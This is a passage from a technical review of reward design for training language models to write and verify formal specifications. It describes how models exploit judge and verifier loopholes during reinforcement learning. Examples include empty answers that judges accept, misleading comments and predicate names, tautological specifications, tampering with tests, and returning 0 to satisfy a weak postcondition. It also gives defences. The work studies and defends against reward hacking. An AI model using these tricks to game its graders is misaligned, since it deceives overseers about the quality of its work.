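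Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two reasons that reward diverges from quality. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something that matters.

One study measured judge error as the share of an answer's newly credited criteria, since the last checkpoint, that every judge on a panel rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving.

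The most common error, at about a third of cases, was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer satisfied only one. A judge can easily make the same mistake with specifications. In the sample audited in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), the most common divergence was a Lean version that covered only part of a multi-part textbook statement. Similarly, a specification for a program that finds the maximum of an array might omit the requirement that the result occur in the array.

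Using a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric omitted. In medicine, after training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, and less than 9% penalised faults. A judge that checks only whether each requested property appears in a specification would have the same imbalance, because it would not penalise an extra clause that overspecifies or a precondition that is too narrow.

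Using a panel of judges in the reward would help if the judges made different mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly accepted 10% of bad specifications and their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.1%. But Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of errors in the weak judge and the strong one, so the judges' errors probably overlap a lot. They also used the panel only for evaluation and did not test training on its verdict.

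### Why a flaw in the judge may go unexploited

Training can only reinforce a trick that the model tries. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only reward. They first taught the model to produce empty answers now and then, such as a lone `{`, which some judges mark as correct. For each pattern they computed its exposure,

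$$N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256), $\hat{p}$ is how often the model produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In the 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it always began with the pattern of highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone picked out the right pattern in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. In three further runs, however, a second pattern with a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 replaced the first one later in training.

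This may be why the FormaRL review found nothing. Suppose one specification in a hundred gives a weak condition a reassuring name, and the judge accepts 80% of these. The exposure is then about 2, just above the lowest value at which a pattern took hold in the main runs. If the rate is one in a thousand, the exposure is 0.2, and a short run would probably never reinforce the trick. The threshold is specific to the set-up of the main runs, so it is only a rough guide. Without training pressure, such tricks seem uncommon. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found no systematic gaming when GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a logical formalization and its proof in one pass.

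A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is to train against. Two related judges had accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. The more accurate one accepted the lone `{` on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. The model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other judge in one.

### Channels open to a specification writer

A specification contains text that has no effect on its meaning but may affect a judge. This version of the specification for `Max` compiles, and Dafny can verify it:

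```
// Exactly as requested: m is the largest element of a.
predicate IsLargestElement(a: array<nat>, m: int)
  reads a
{
  forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
}

// the method's postcondition:
ensures IsLargestElement(a, m)
```

It is only the weak specification, but the comment and the name both claim more. The evidence that such text works varies by channel.

| Channel | Evidence | Defence |
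|---|---|---|
| Request copied into the answer | Training without a compilation check (FormaRL) | Require compilation |
| Full conditions, trivial conclusion | Outputs that passed a judge (Yu and colleagues) | Check for vacuity |
| Missing requirement | Training in medicine and science (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Grade each requirement |
| Comments that claim correctness | Tests of judges on ordinary code | Strip comments |
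| Reassuring names | Tests of judges on ordinary code | Rename |
| Definitions weaker than their names | Inferred, with isolated examples | Expand definitions |

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested language-model judges on ordinary code. Comments that declared the code correct, claims of authority and longer variable names all made the judges more favourable, and these biases persisted after attempts to mitigate them. Judges of specifications may share these biases, and training may lead models to exploit them, but both claims are inferences.

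There is even less evidence about definitions. The judge's prompt in *Lean-GAP* (2026) includes a warning that a definition with the body `True` makes any theorem that uses it meaningless. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which the problem concerned a design by Max and the model formalized this with a predicate called `Adores`. The judge missed the change of meaning even though the predicate's name revealed it.

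Stripping comments is an incomplete defence because it leaves string literals in place. A model could write `ensures "m is the largest element" != ""`, which is always true and repeats the request to the judge. Replacing `IsLargestElement` with `P` forces the judge to read the predicate's body, but it also removes accurate names that make long specifications easier to understand. Library names can't be replaced this way because their definitions are outside the answer. *AIProver* (2026) handles them by telling the translating model to look up what a library predicate means before using it.

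Hiding the request through back-translation prevents the judge from using it to fill gaps in the specification, but this works only together with the other defences. A translator that sees `IsLargestElement` may well write "returns the largest element" from the name alone, and the comparison with the request would then succeed even if the body is wrong.

Blocking one exploit can also lead a model to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and in each run the model came to exploit another.

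## AuXSpec: tests and judges combined in one reward

Tests and judges miss different faults. A specification that only lists the tested cases passes every test, but a judge can see that it contains no general rule. A judge may accept a specification that lacks a condition, but a test with a well-chosen wrong output can expose the omission. *AuXSpec* gives the full reward only to specifications that satisfy both the tests and the judge. Its models receive the problem description, the input constraints and a few test cases, but no program.

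The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 19,000 examples each. They then ran reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks. In 8,281 of these, the model had to write a specification, and in the rest it had to write a program to meet a given one. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. All the problems had a single accepted answer, so these runs provide little evidence about overspecification.

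### Two postconditions for one problem

Each answer contains two versions of the postcondition. The declarative version defines what makes an output correct, and the executable version is a function that Lean can run. Here is an invented example in AuXSpec's format, for a problem that asks for the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence (a "sublist" in Lean) of a list.

```
-- declarative postcondition
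def longest_spec (s : List Int) (r : Nat) : Prop :=
  (∃ t : List Int, t.Sublist s ∧ t.Pairwise (· < ·) ∧ t.length = r) ∧
  (∀ t : List Int, t.Sublist s → t.Pairwise (· < ·) → t.length ≤ r)

-- executable postcondition
def longest_check (s : List Int) (r : Nat) : Bool := decide (
  (∃ t ∈ s.sublists, t.Pairwise (· < ·) ∧ t.length = r) ∧
  (∀ t ∈ s.sublists, t.Pairwise (· < ·) → t.length ≤ r))

-- agreement theorem
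theorem longest_check_iff_spec (s : List Int) (r : Nat)
    (h : isValidInput s) :
    longest_check s r ↔ longest_spec s r := by sorry
```

In the declarative version, `t` ranges over every list of integers, so Lean cannot try them all. The executable version builds the sublists of `s` and checks each one. The list [3, 1, 2] has only eight sublists, so a test on it runs immediately. The model also writes the precondition, the predicate `isValidInput`.

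Without an executable version of the declarative postcondition, each test requires a proof, such as a proof that the postcondition rejects 1 as the answer for [3, 1, 2]. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns each test into a Lean statement, tries to prove or refute it automatically, and uses a language-model judge when the attempt is inconclusive. AuXSpec needs only one theorem per specification, which states that the declarative and executable postconditions agree on all valid inputs. After that, any number of tests can run as ordinary code.

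For 35.5% of the problems in AuXSpec's own dataset, Lean could derive the executable version from the declarative one, so the two agreed by construction. The others needed a proof that the two versions agreed, with a median length of 112 lines. A proving agent typically took about eight minutes in the cases where the researchers recorded the time. That is too slow for a reward that has to score hundreds of thousands of answers, so training leaves the theorem unproved, as in the listing.

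The tests run only the executable postcondition, but a later proof about a program would use the declarative one. A model could write a careful executable version for the tests and a nearly empty declarative version, and only the judges could catch this. When the researchers proved that the two versions agree for all 3,037 problems in the dataset, they found errors in 31, mostly in the declarative postcondition. All 31 had passed the tests and the judges.

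### The reward, stage by stage

An answer earns the value of the first stage it fails, or 1 if it passes every stage and its specification is declarative. The table also shows how often the 27B model's specification answers, including repairs of earlier attempts, ended at each stage over the whole run.

| Outcome | Reward | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed answer | 0 | 0.3% |
| Fails to compile | 0.1 | 29.2% |
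| Fails a test | 0.2 | 17.0% |
| Tests differ from the given ones | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Tautological | 0.1 | 7.7% |
| Judges find a fault in its meaning | 0.4 | 17.2% |
| Passes, but enumerative | 0.4 | 1.9% |
| Passes, declarative | 1 | 24.7% |

AuXSpec calls a specification tautological if it computes the answer instead of stating what makes an answer correct. A tautological specification for the example above could be `r = lengthByTable s`, where `lengthByTable` fills in a table of best lengths. Such a specification can be exact and still repeat a bug, like the postconditions discussed in the section on equivalence scores that restate a program. The judge makes an exception when the problem itself prescribes the calculation.

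An enumerative specification states the problem's condition over a list of candidates that the specification constructs. If a model used the body of `longest_check` as its declarative postcondition, the specification would be enumerative but still correct, because `s.sublists` contains every sublist of `s`. The lower reward therefore reflects a preference about form, and AuXSpec's evaluation accepts enumerative specifications.

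The model has to write the given tests into its own Lean file, as commands that stop compilation if a check fails. It could therefore tamper with them. The researchers added a rule against each shortcut they foresaw.

| Shortcut | What it would achieve | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial tests such as `#guard true` | A pass that tests nothing | Test not counted; 0.1 if too few remain |
| Changing a given test | A pass against a different expected result | 0.1 |
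| Special-casing tested inputs or copying the tests | A pass on every test without a general rule | 0 |
| Excluding one tested value from the valid inputs | A pass without stating the real constraint | 0 |
| `sorry`, `admit`, an axiom or `native_decide` in the definitions | Compilation without the usual checks | 0.1 |
| Returning a failed answer unchanged as its repair | The credit the failed answer already had | 0 |

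A specification normally needs 12 tests that call its own definitions. The tests check that it accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. In one problem, arrays may contain only 0, 1 and 2, and the tests include [3] as an invalid input. A model could pass that test by excluding only the list [3], which is the shortcut in the fourth row.

The tampering rules rarely applied. About 1% of the 27B model's specification answers had too few tests, hard-coding or unchanged repairs, and another 1% had altered or missing tests. Tautologies were much more common.

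### Why a tautology earns less than a failed test

A tautological specification compiles and passes every test, but it earns half the reward of one that fails a test because of how partial credit works when every answer in a group fails.

An all-or-nothing reward would have given no learning signal in groups where no answer succeeded. These made up 37% of the 27B model's specification groups and 47% of the 9B model's. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on rewards for intermediate steps, points out that partial credit helps only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. AuXSpec's stages produced such differences in more than 86% of the groups without a success. But in those groups, training reinforces the failure with the highest reward, so the reward values assigned to the stages determine which kind of failure the model learns.

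AuXSpec computes the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\sigma_{\mathrm{batch}}}$$

The mean comes from the answers to the same prompt and $\sigma_{\mathrm{batch}}$ from the whole batch. Only the numerator affects the sign. Suppose that, of 16 answers, six don't compile, four fail a test, three are tautological and three have a fault in their meaning. If a tautology earns $t$, its numerator is

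$$t - \frac{6(0.1) + 4(0.2) + 3t + 3(0.4)}{16} = \frac{13\,(t - 0.2)}{16}$$

A tautology is reinforced if it earns more than 0.2, the average reward of the other 13 answers. The next table compares this group with one in which two of the non-compiling answers are replaced by answers that pass every stage.

| Reward for a tautology | No answer passes | Two answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -0.08 | -0.19 |
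| 0.3 | +0.08 | -0.03 |

At 0.3, tautologies reduce the reward on problems the model can solve but increase it on problems it can't. The model is also most likely to use tautologies on the problems it can't solve, since it may be able to write an algorithm even when it can't state the condition.

The researchers found the same pattern when they replayed their training data and recomputed the advantages with a different reward for one outcome. At a reward of 0.3, tautologies had a positive advantage in groups where nothing passed. At 0.1, their average advantage was negative regardless of how many answers passed, although a tautology ties with the other answers in its group if they all fail to compile. Similarly, 58.3% of the specification repairs that altered or omitted given tests would have had a positive advantage at a reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8% at 0.1.

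A replay shows the direction of the next update for answers the model has already written, but not how the model would have changed over a full run. Nobody has reported a run in which tautologies earned a reward of 0.3. The prediction is plausible, though, because tautologies grew to more than half of the model's specifications in the run without judges, where they earned the full reward.

By the same reasoning, the reward can reinforce incomplete specifications on problems the model never solves. If a specification passes the tests but the judges find a condition missing, it earns 0.4, the most any unsuccessful answer can get. In the replay, the advantages of these specifications were sometimes positive and sometimes negative and averaged near zero, so the overall reinforcement was small.

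Dividing by the batch's standard deviation also limits GRPO's magnification of small reward differences. If 15 answers earn 0.1 and one earns 0.2, GRPO would give that one answer an advantage of 3.9. With a batch standard deviation of 0.3, the advantage is about 0.3. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) uses the same combination in mathematical reasoning to make training with small groups more stable. For specifications, it also keeps minor quirks in the partial credit from producing large advantages.

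### Partial credit that pays only for a while

Some partial credit is supposed to be temporary. A correct but slow program earns 0.5 in the programming tasks. "Slow" means more than about ten million steps on the largest allowed input when a substantially faster method exists. The 27B model first learned to exploit this credit and then gave it up:

| Training steps, 27B model | Slow programs as a share of correct ones |
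|---|---|
| 1–20 | 14.5% |
| 81–100 | 67.4% |
| End of the run | 0.4% |

Early on, few groups contained a fast correct program, so a slow one scored above average and training made slow programs more common. As fast programs appeared, they raised the average, and the mean advantage of slow programs fell from +0.10 in the first 40 steps to -0.17 in the last 48. In the replay, a value of 0.5 makes the advantage negative once two of the 16 answers pass every stage, while a value of 0.8 would require about six.

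Slow programs still made up 30.4% of the 9B model's correct programs at the end of training, because its groups less often contained a fast program to compare them with. AuXSpec's main evaluation accepts slow programs, so the headline score doesn't show this. If slow programs count as failures, the 9B model's success rate on the held-out problems falls from 77.1% to 44.7%. The 27B model, trained with the same reward values, mostly moved on from slow programs to fast ones, and its success rate falls only from 94.8% to 88.0%.

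Enumerative specifications fell from 17.0% to 2.8% of the 27B model's otherwise accepted specifications. With a score of 0.4, their advantage turns negative when three of 16 answers pass, compared with 14 if they earned full marks. Practice at repair probably also helped. When the 27B model had to revise an enumerative specification, 74.1% of its attempts produced a declarative one that passed every stage, compared with 54.6% for the 9B model.

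This decline is less certain than a decline in slow programs confirmed by timing would be, because judges assigned both labels and nobody timed the programs. For specifications, the judge that labels an answer "enumerative" also sets its reward. A model could satisfy that judge by hiding the constructed list behind a helper definition, and the reported share of enumerative specifications would still fall. The expert review described below makes serious deception of this kind unlikely, but it examined correctness, not form.

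### Removing the tests or the judges

The researchers retrained the 9B model with one half of the reward missing. The next table compares the runs after similar numbers of training prompts, showing the percentage of single answers that succeeded on the held-out problems (AuXSpec-Test) and on Verina with no tests in the prompt.

| Reward | Training prompts | Specifications, AuXSpec-Test | Specifications, Verina | Programs, AuXSpec-Test |
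|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judges | 4,162 | 34.9 | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| Judges only | 4,111 | 24.3 | 65.1 | 34.4 |
| Tests only | 4,556 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 |

The run rewarded on tests alone seemed better until the model began copying its test cases, as an earlier section described. After 3,030 prompts, that model already scored 35.8% on AuXSpec-Test, while the model trained with the full reward was still slightly below that level after 4,162. Anyone who stopped the comparison there would have concluded that the judges were unnecessary.

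Using judges without tests hurt program quality most. Around step 50, the judges-only reward accepted about half of the model's programs, compared with a fifth when the tests also ran. Most of the difference must be programs that would have failed a test but got past the judges, which can't reliably tell what a program does by reading it.

Running the tests added more than 10 points to specification scores on AuXSpec-Test but only about 2 on Verina, possibly because AuXSpec-Test also runs the executable postcondition on its tests, so practice at writing one that works helps more there. Each variant ran only once, so a 2-point difference means little. These results suggest that, for specifications, the judges provided most of the training signal that carried over to Verina, and that the tests mattered mainly for code that has to run.

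### Scores with and without visible tests

AuXSpec-Test is not independent of the reward because the same judges decide what passes. Verina is closer to independent because its scorer uses no AuXSpec judges. The scorer compares a specification with a hand-checked reference on test cases, typically 5 positive and 12 negative ones per problem.

AuXSpec's headline result is that single-answer success on Verina rose during reinforcement learning from 37.3% to 87.0% for the 9B model and from 57.3% to 91.9% for the 27B model. AuXSpec says of this result that the scoring tests were absent from the prompt, but its results table lists these figures under prompts that include test cases. The tests-only run scored about as high under the same conditions by restating its tests, so a high score there doesn't require a general specification. With no tests in the prompt, the final models score 73.7% and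 84.5%.

These lower figures still show a large improvement. The 9B model scored 34.9% without visible tests before reinforcement learning, so its score more than doubled on a benchmark not used in training.

| 9B model, full reward | AuXSpec-Test | Verina, tests in the prompt | Verina, no tests in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.1 | 37.3 | 34.9 |
| Step 70 | 21.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 |
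| Step 140 | 34.9 | 71.7 | 67.3 |
| Step 210 | 46.7 | 84.8 | 73.4 |
| Step 434 (end) | 58.6 | 87.0 | 73.7 |

In the second half of the run, the score that shares its judges with the reward rose another 12 points, while the score on Verina without tests barely moved. The benefit of seeing the tests grew from about 2 points to 13.

A mild Goodhart effect could produce a stall like this, but there are more benign explanations. The training prompts always included tests, so the model may have become better at using them to clarify a description and gained nothing when they were missing. The remaining Verina problems may also be harder. Other models benefit from visible tests without that training, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which gains 8 points. AuXSpec doesn't discuss the stall. Reading the specifications that pass Verina only when the tests are visible would show how many contain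 copied cases.

Comparisons with other models shift in the same way. The 9B model slightly beats Claude Opus 5 on AuXSpec-Test (58.6% to 57.7%) but trails it on Verina without visible tests (73.7% to 77.8%). Claude was not trained on these judges. The 27B model leads on both.

Judges can also give the model feedback after training. On 75 difficult contest problems, the 27B model produced an acceptable specification within 16 attempts for 82.7% of problems when it could revise its answer using compiler messages and the judges' comments, compared with 61.3% when the 16 attempts were independent. The same judges also gave the final verdict, so some of the gain may come from revisions that passed the judges without fixing the fault. No humans reviewed these outputs.

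### Proofs and expert review of the accepted specifications

After training, the researchers took one accepted specification for each AuXSpec-Test problem that a model had solved and tried to prove the agreement theorem, which states that the specification's two postconditions agree. They succeeded for 251 of 253 specifications from the 27B model and 246 of 248 from the 9B model, 99.2% in both cases. Three of the four failures had a counterexample, and the fourth involved floating-point arithmetic, about which Lean could prove nothing.

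This closes the gap described earlier, because many proofs would have failed if training had taught the models to pair a careful executable postcondition with an empty declarative one.

Agreement doesn't show that either postcondition is right. The theorem has the form

$$\mathrm{Valid}(x) \Rightarrow \big(\mathrm{Exec}(x, y) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Decl}(x, y)\big)$$

and the user's request appears nowhere in it. Suppose a model reads "strictly increasing" as "never decreasing" and writes `≤` for `<` in both versions of the example. The theorem still holds, but for the list [2, 2] both versions require 2, when the correct answer is 1. The theorem also says nothing about inputs that `isValidInput` excludes, and it doesn't show that this predicate admits the right ones.

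AuXSpec-Test itself contained such errors. One researcher checked all 300 problems by hand and found nine wrong specifications whose agreement theorems had already been proved. Proof attempts revealed two errors that the researcher had missed. In one, a clause of the form `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B` looked right, but Lean groups it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`, so the postcondition rejected every output.

Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications, 50 from each trained model, to check whether they matched the request. They did not know which model had written each specification or the judges' verdicts. They confirmed 90 as correct (43 from the 27B model and 47 from the 9B model) and agreed on all 20 that both of them read. The 95% interval for the true share of correct specifications is about 83% to 94%. With samples this small, the difference between the models could easily be chance.

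All ten errors were in the validity predicate, which admitted inputs that the problem rules out. Three specifications lacked a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer, three a limit on values or characters, three a structural condition on the input, and one a time format. None of the 100 specifications had a wrong postcondition. This is good evidence against widespread gaming of the judges on AuXSpec-Test, although finding no wrong postconditions in 100 specifications is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

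The errors are in the conditions on the input, which the reward barely checks. The judge of overall quality leaves these conditions to the validity predicate and doesn't check whether they are there, so only a few test inputs cover them. A typical problem has three invalid inputs, too few to represent every constraint. The researchers also ran random tests against the reference predicates, but random inputs rarely fall on the boundary of a missing constraint.

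These predicates are too broad, whereas a reward for proof success favours preconditions that are too narrow. AuXSpec's reward doesn't require a proof that a program meets the specification, so excluding difficult inputs earns a model nothing, and it loses little reward if it fails to exclude impossible ones. The postconditions are still correct on every input the problem allows, but anyone who later proves a program against such a specification must handle inputs that can never occur, and the program may fail on some of them. The review didn't include the models before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it whether training made these omissions more common. The researchers propose adding a judge that compares the validity predicate with the stated constraints.

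## Proof rewards when the given specifications are weak

The model that Yan and colleagues trained wrote its own specifications and could loosen them to get a proof. Tan (2026) instead gave a model fixed specifications and trained it to write the code and the proof (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, master's thesis, MIT). But some of the given specifications required so little, or revealed so much of the solution, that the model could earn the full reward without working it out.

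### The first run

The tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding*, which used a language model to turn programming problems from APPS, a Python collection, into Dafny specifications. Each prompt contained a plain-language description of the problem, the specification, a method with an empty body, and sometimes helper functions. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation, or 883 in total. The benchmark also had 883 APPS specifications before quality checks reduced the set to 677, so the run may have included tasks that those checks had removed.

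Tan trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight answers per prompt, using a variant of GRPO that skips any prompt whose answers all earn the same reward. Tan also left out the usual KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. An answer earned 1.0 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The scoring program also gave 0 to any answer whose `requires` and `ensures` clauses differed from the originals, or that contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, which bypass verification.

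| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward | Share of validation answers that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.022 | 0–2.2% |
| Step 430 (best) | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53.4–58.1% |
| Step 500 (last) | 0.752 | 0.539 | 48.8–53.9% |

The last column is a calculation, because the reward mixes two outcomes. If a share $v$ of answers verify, at most $1 - v$ can earn the 0.1 for compiling, so an average reward $R$ implies

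$$\frac{R - 0.1}{0.9} \le v \le R$$

The untrained model's score of 0.022 could come entirely from programs that compiled but failed verification. By step 430, more than half the answers must have verified, so the model learned to pass the verifier.

Tan reads the late gap between training and validation as overfitting, which is plausible because the model had seen each training task about 13 times. The fall in validation reward is weaker evidence, since chance could explain much of it. The fall is about 11 tasks out of 265, each answered once, and it starts from a peak that was the best of about 100 measurements.

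Overfitting also differs from reward hacking. The validation tasks share the flaws of the training tasks, so a trick that works on loose specifications raises both the training and validation scores. Tan found the hacking by reading outputs.

### Returning zero and calling the helper

One task, Cowbell Packing, asks for a method that takes two integers and a sequence of integers and returns one integer. Its only postcondition is:

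```
ensures result >= 0
```

The trained model wrote `result := 0;`, which Dafny accepts. The postcondition doesn't mention packing, so any non-negative number would do.

In another task, the specification came with a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes the answer as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The method has to return a non-negative result that equals the function's value:

```
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
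```

Here the model wrote `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`. Tan classifies both answers as specification hacking and calls the second pattern specification leakage, because the specification contains the solution.

The two answers should be judged differently. Tan's prompt described the cowbell problem in words, and a program that always returns 0 ignores that description, although the reward gave the model no reason to use it. *A benchmark for vericoding* is more lenient in its review of successful answers, saying that models had "correctly" given trivial solutions to weak specifications. But those models normally saw only the formal specification, so they had no way to know that anybody wanted more.

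The farm answer satisfies the specification and, if the formula is right, the description too. A programmer who found `RemainingFarmArea` in a codebase would be expected to call it. *AuXSpec* requires the model that plans its programs to use an accepted definition unless the definition is too slow or has the wrong structure. Writing out `a * b - a - b + 1` by hand would show no more skill than calling the function. The task is at fault because it offers no practice at devising an algorithm.

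Speed is the exception. A specification may define its answer with a simple recursive function that takes exponential time, and a method that calls this function would verify but be too slow to use on large inputs. Dafny proves that a program terminates but does not check how long it takes. If the description asks for an efficient program, the model is also at fault for calling the slow function.

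One way task designers have tried to prevent leakage is to mark a Dafny function as `ghost`, so that specifications can use it but executable code can't call it. *A benchmark for vericoding* does this but describes it as a partial remedy, since a model can still copy the function's body. Copying the body is enough to pass the farm task.

Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, found that leakage is common in the Verina benchmark. In one example, the specification for counting numbers below a threshold calls a library function that does the counting, and the model's program makes the same call. They also consider CLEVER's non-computable specifications only a partial remedy, because a model can easily turn, for example, the relation that defines the Fibonacci numbers back into a recursive program.

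Their own approach keeps the leaky specifications and restricts the code. The program has to be imperative, with loops and changing variables, and may use library functions only for steps that take constant time. A language model checks whether the code follows this rule. The restriction makes the counting task a real exercise, because the model being trained has to write a loop and prove that it agrees with the library call. It would change nothing for the farm task, whose formula already takes constant time.

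### Why training finds the flawed tasks first

GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. If each of $K$ answers verifies with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^K - (1 - p)^K$$

Suppose the model starts training able to solve a loosely specified task 20% of the time and a properly specified one 0.5% of the time. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, verification gives a training signal in 83% of groups for the loose task and about 4% for the proper one. Early training therefore mostly reinforces whatever works on the loose tasks.

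The effect weakens later in training. Once the model always solves a loose task, every answer earns 1.0 and the task drops out of training. On a properly specified task, a program that returns 0 normally fails verification, so the model has no lasting reason to write one. The main damage may be an inflated score and wasted computation rather than a general habit of cheating. Tan did not test whether the habit spreads.

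The 0.1 reward for compiling, like the partial credit in *AuXSpec*, reinforces the highest-scoring failed answers when no answer succeeds. Tan saw the model settle on templates that compile, and treats this as a weaker form of the same problem.

### How much of the reward came from hacking

Nobody knows what share of the tasks are flawed. Tan's diagnosis of hacking rests on five validation tasks, under 2% of the set, whose outputs the training program logged at each checkpoint. The answers became short and then hardly changed, which fits hacking but would also fit a model that had found short correct solutions. Tan does not say how many of the five tasks were flawed. If two were, and the five were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of flawed tasks would run from about 5% to 85%.

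In the benchmark's own inspection of successful answers in Dafny, Verus and Lean, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The comparison is rough because those answers came from much stronger models, which could also solve properly specified tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model probably gets a larger share of its successes from tasks with flawed specifications.

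APPS problems come with tests, but Tan does not report running the verified programs on them. Doing so, after converting the inputs, would have directly measured how many of the programs solve the original problem. The cowbell program would fail these tests, and the farm program should pass.

The thesis does define a measure called the hack rate. It starts from strict success, which requires an answer to verify, to leave the protected parts of the task unchanged and to avoid constructs that bypass the proof:

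$$\mathrm{StrictSuccess} = \mathrm{RawPass} \wedge \mathrm{SpecPreserved} \wedge \mathrm{NoForbiddenConstructs}$$

$$\mathrm{HackRate} = \Pr[\mathrm{StrictSuccess} = 0 \mid \mathrm{RawPass} = 1]$$

The protected parts are the method's signature and types, the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and any termination or framing annotations supplied with the task. The next table applies the definition to the two answers above and an invented third.

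| Answer | Verifies | Strict success | Does what the description asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbells: returns 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Cowbells: changes the postcondition to `ensures true` and returns 0 | yes | no | no |
| Farm: calls the helper | yes | yes | yes, if the formula is right |

The hack rate counts only the middle answer, because it detects changes to the specification and a model has no need to change one that was weak from the start. A model that returned 0 on every weak task would have a hack rate of zero. Most of the changes that the measure detects already earned no reward, so the rate among fully rewarded answers would have been close to zero in any case. The chapter on training does not report this rate.

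### Filtering the tasks

Tan responded by removing flawed tasks before training. Claude Opus 4.5 rated every Dafny task in the benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, leakage and the specification's faithfulness to the description. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. The filter was also meant to allow slight leakage and exclude heavy leakage, but the printed formula leaves the cutoff unclear. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks, which Tan split into 919 for training and 230 for testing.

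Only 29% of the APPS tasks passed the filter, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources, so the first run had used the part of the benchmark that Claude rated worst. Some of the APPS tasks that were removed may just have been easy, since the filter also removes easy tasks.

Tan does not compare Claude's ratings with human ones, and reading a specification may not be enough to judge its quality. Sosso and colleagues classified the 80 flawed reference specifications in CLEVER and traced 48 of the errors to how the condition was encoded in Lean. In 15 problems the specification had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P then Q", and in 12 Lean grouped the symbols differently than the writer intended. A reader who knows what the specification is meant to require can easily miss such errors. They can also make a specification impossible to satisfy, in which case the task never gives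 a reward.

A mechanical check can find weak postconditions without a rater. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input. To test whether a specification is strong, the paper's tool calls the method twice on the same input and uses Dafny to prove that the results are equal. This works for the same reason as the equivalence check of Zeng and colleagues. If the proof fails, the tool makes small changes to the program and looks for a version that still verifies but returns a different output for some input.

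One of these changes replaces the whole body with default values, which is the cowbell trick. It exposed a weak specification in a task about adding rungs to a ladder, where the postcondition was again `result >= 0`. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the altered one returns 0. VeriEquivBench had labelled this specification strong. Silva and colleagues proved that 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in the benchmark's single-method files allow more than one output. Those labels reflect what a language model had been asked to write, so they provide little evidence of how well Claude rates existing specifications. People also label weak specifications as strong, though less often. In a benchmark of 218 methods with human labels, 19 specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak.

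This check would not flag the farm task, because the task's postcondition fixes the answer exactly. The specification is about as good as possible, and the task is poor only as an exercise. The check would also reject legitimate tasks with several correct answers, as an equivalence score would.

It needs a verified program to start from. Tan's tasks don't include one, but training produces them. If two verified answers to the same prompt return different results on a permitted input, the specification is weak in this sense. The comparison would work best early in training, before every answer to the cowbell task returns 0.

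### The run on filtered tasks

Tan then repeated the single-attempt training on the filtered tasks. Validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. The decline is not a Goodhart effect either, because the rewarded score itself fell. Tan does not identify the cause. One possibility is unstable training, since there was no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

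The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 cannot be attributed to hacking, because the two task sets are not comparable. The filtered set draws on eight sources instead of one, excludes easy tasks, and requires answers in JSON, a format the model had to learn first. Even a model that had never exploited a weak specification would probably have scored lower on it. Scoring the first model separately on the sound and flawed tasks in its own validation set would have isolated the effect of hacking.

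Filtering made the reward more faithful but, as Tan acknowledges, also scarcer. The remaining tasks are harder, so more groups consist entirely of failed attempts, from which the model learns nothing about verification. This trade-off also matters when models propose their own training tasks, since easy tasks with loose specifications are the simplest to produce.

### Several attempts with error messages

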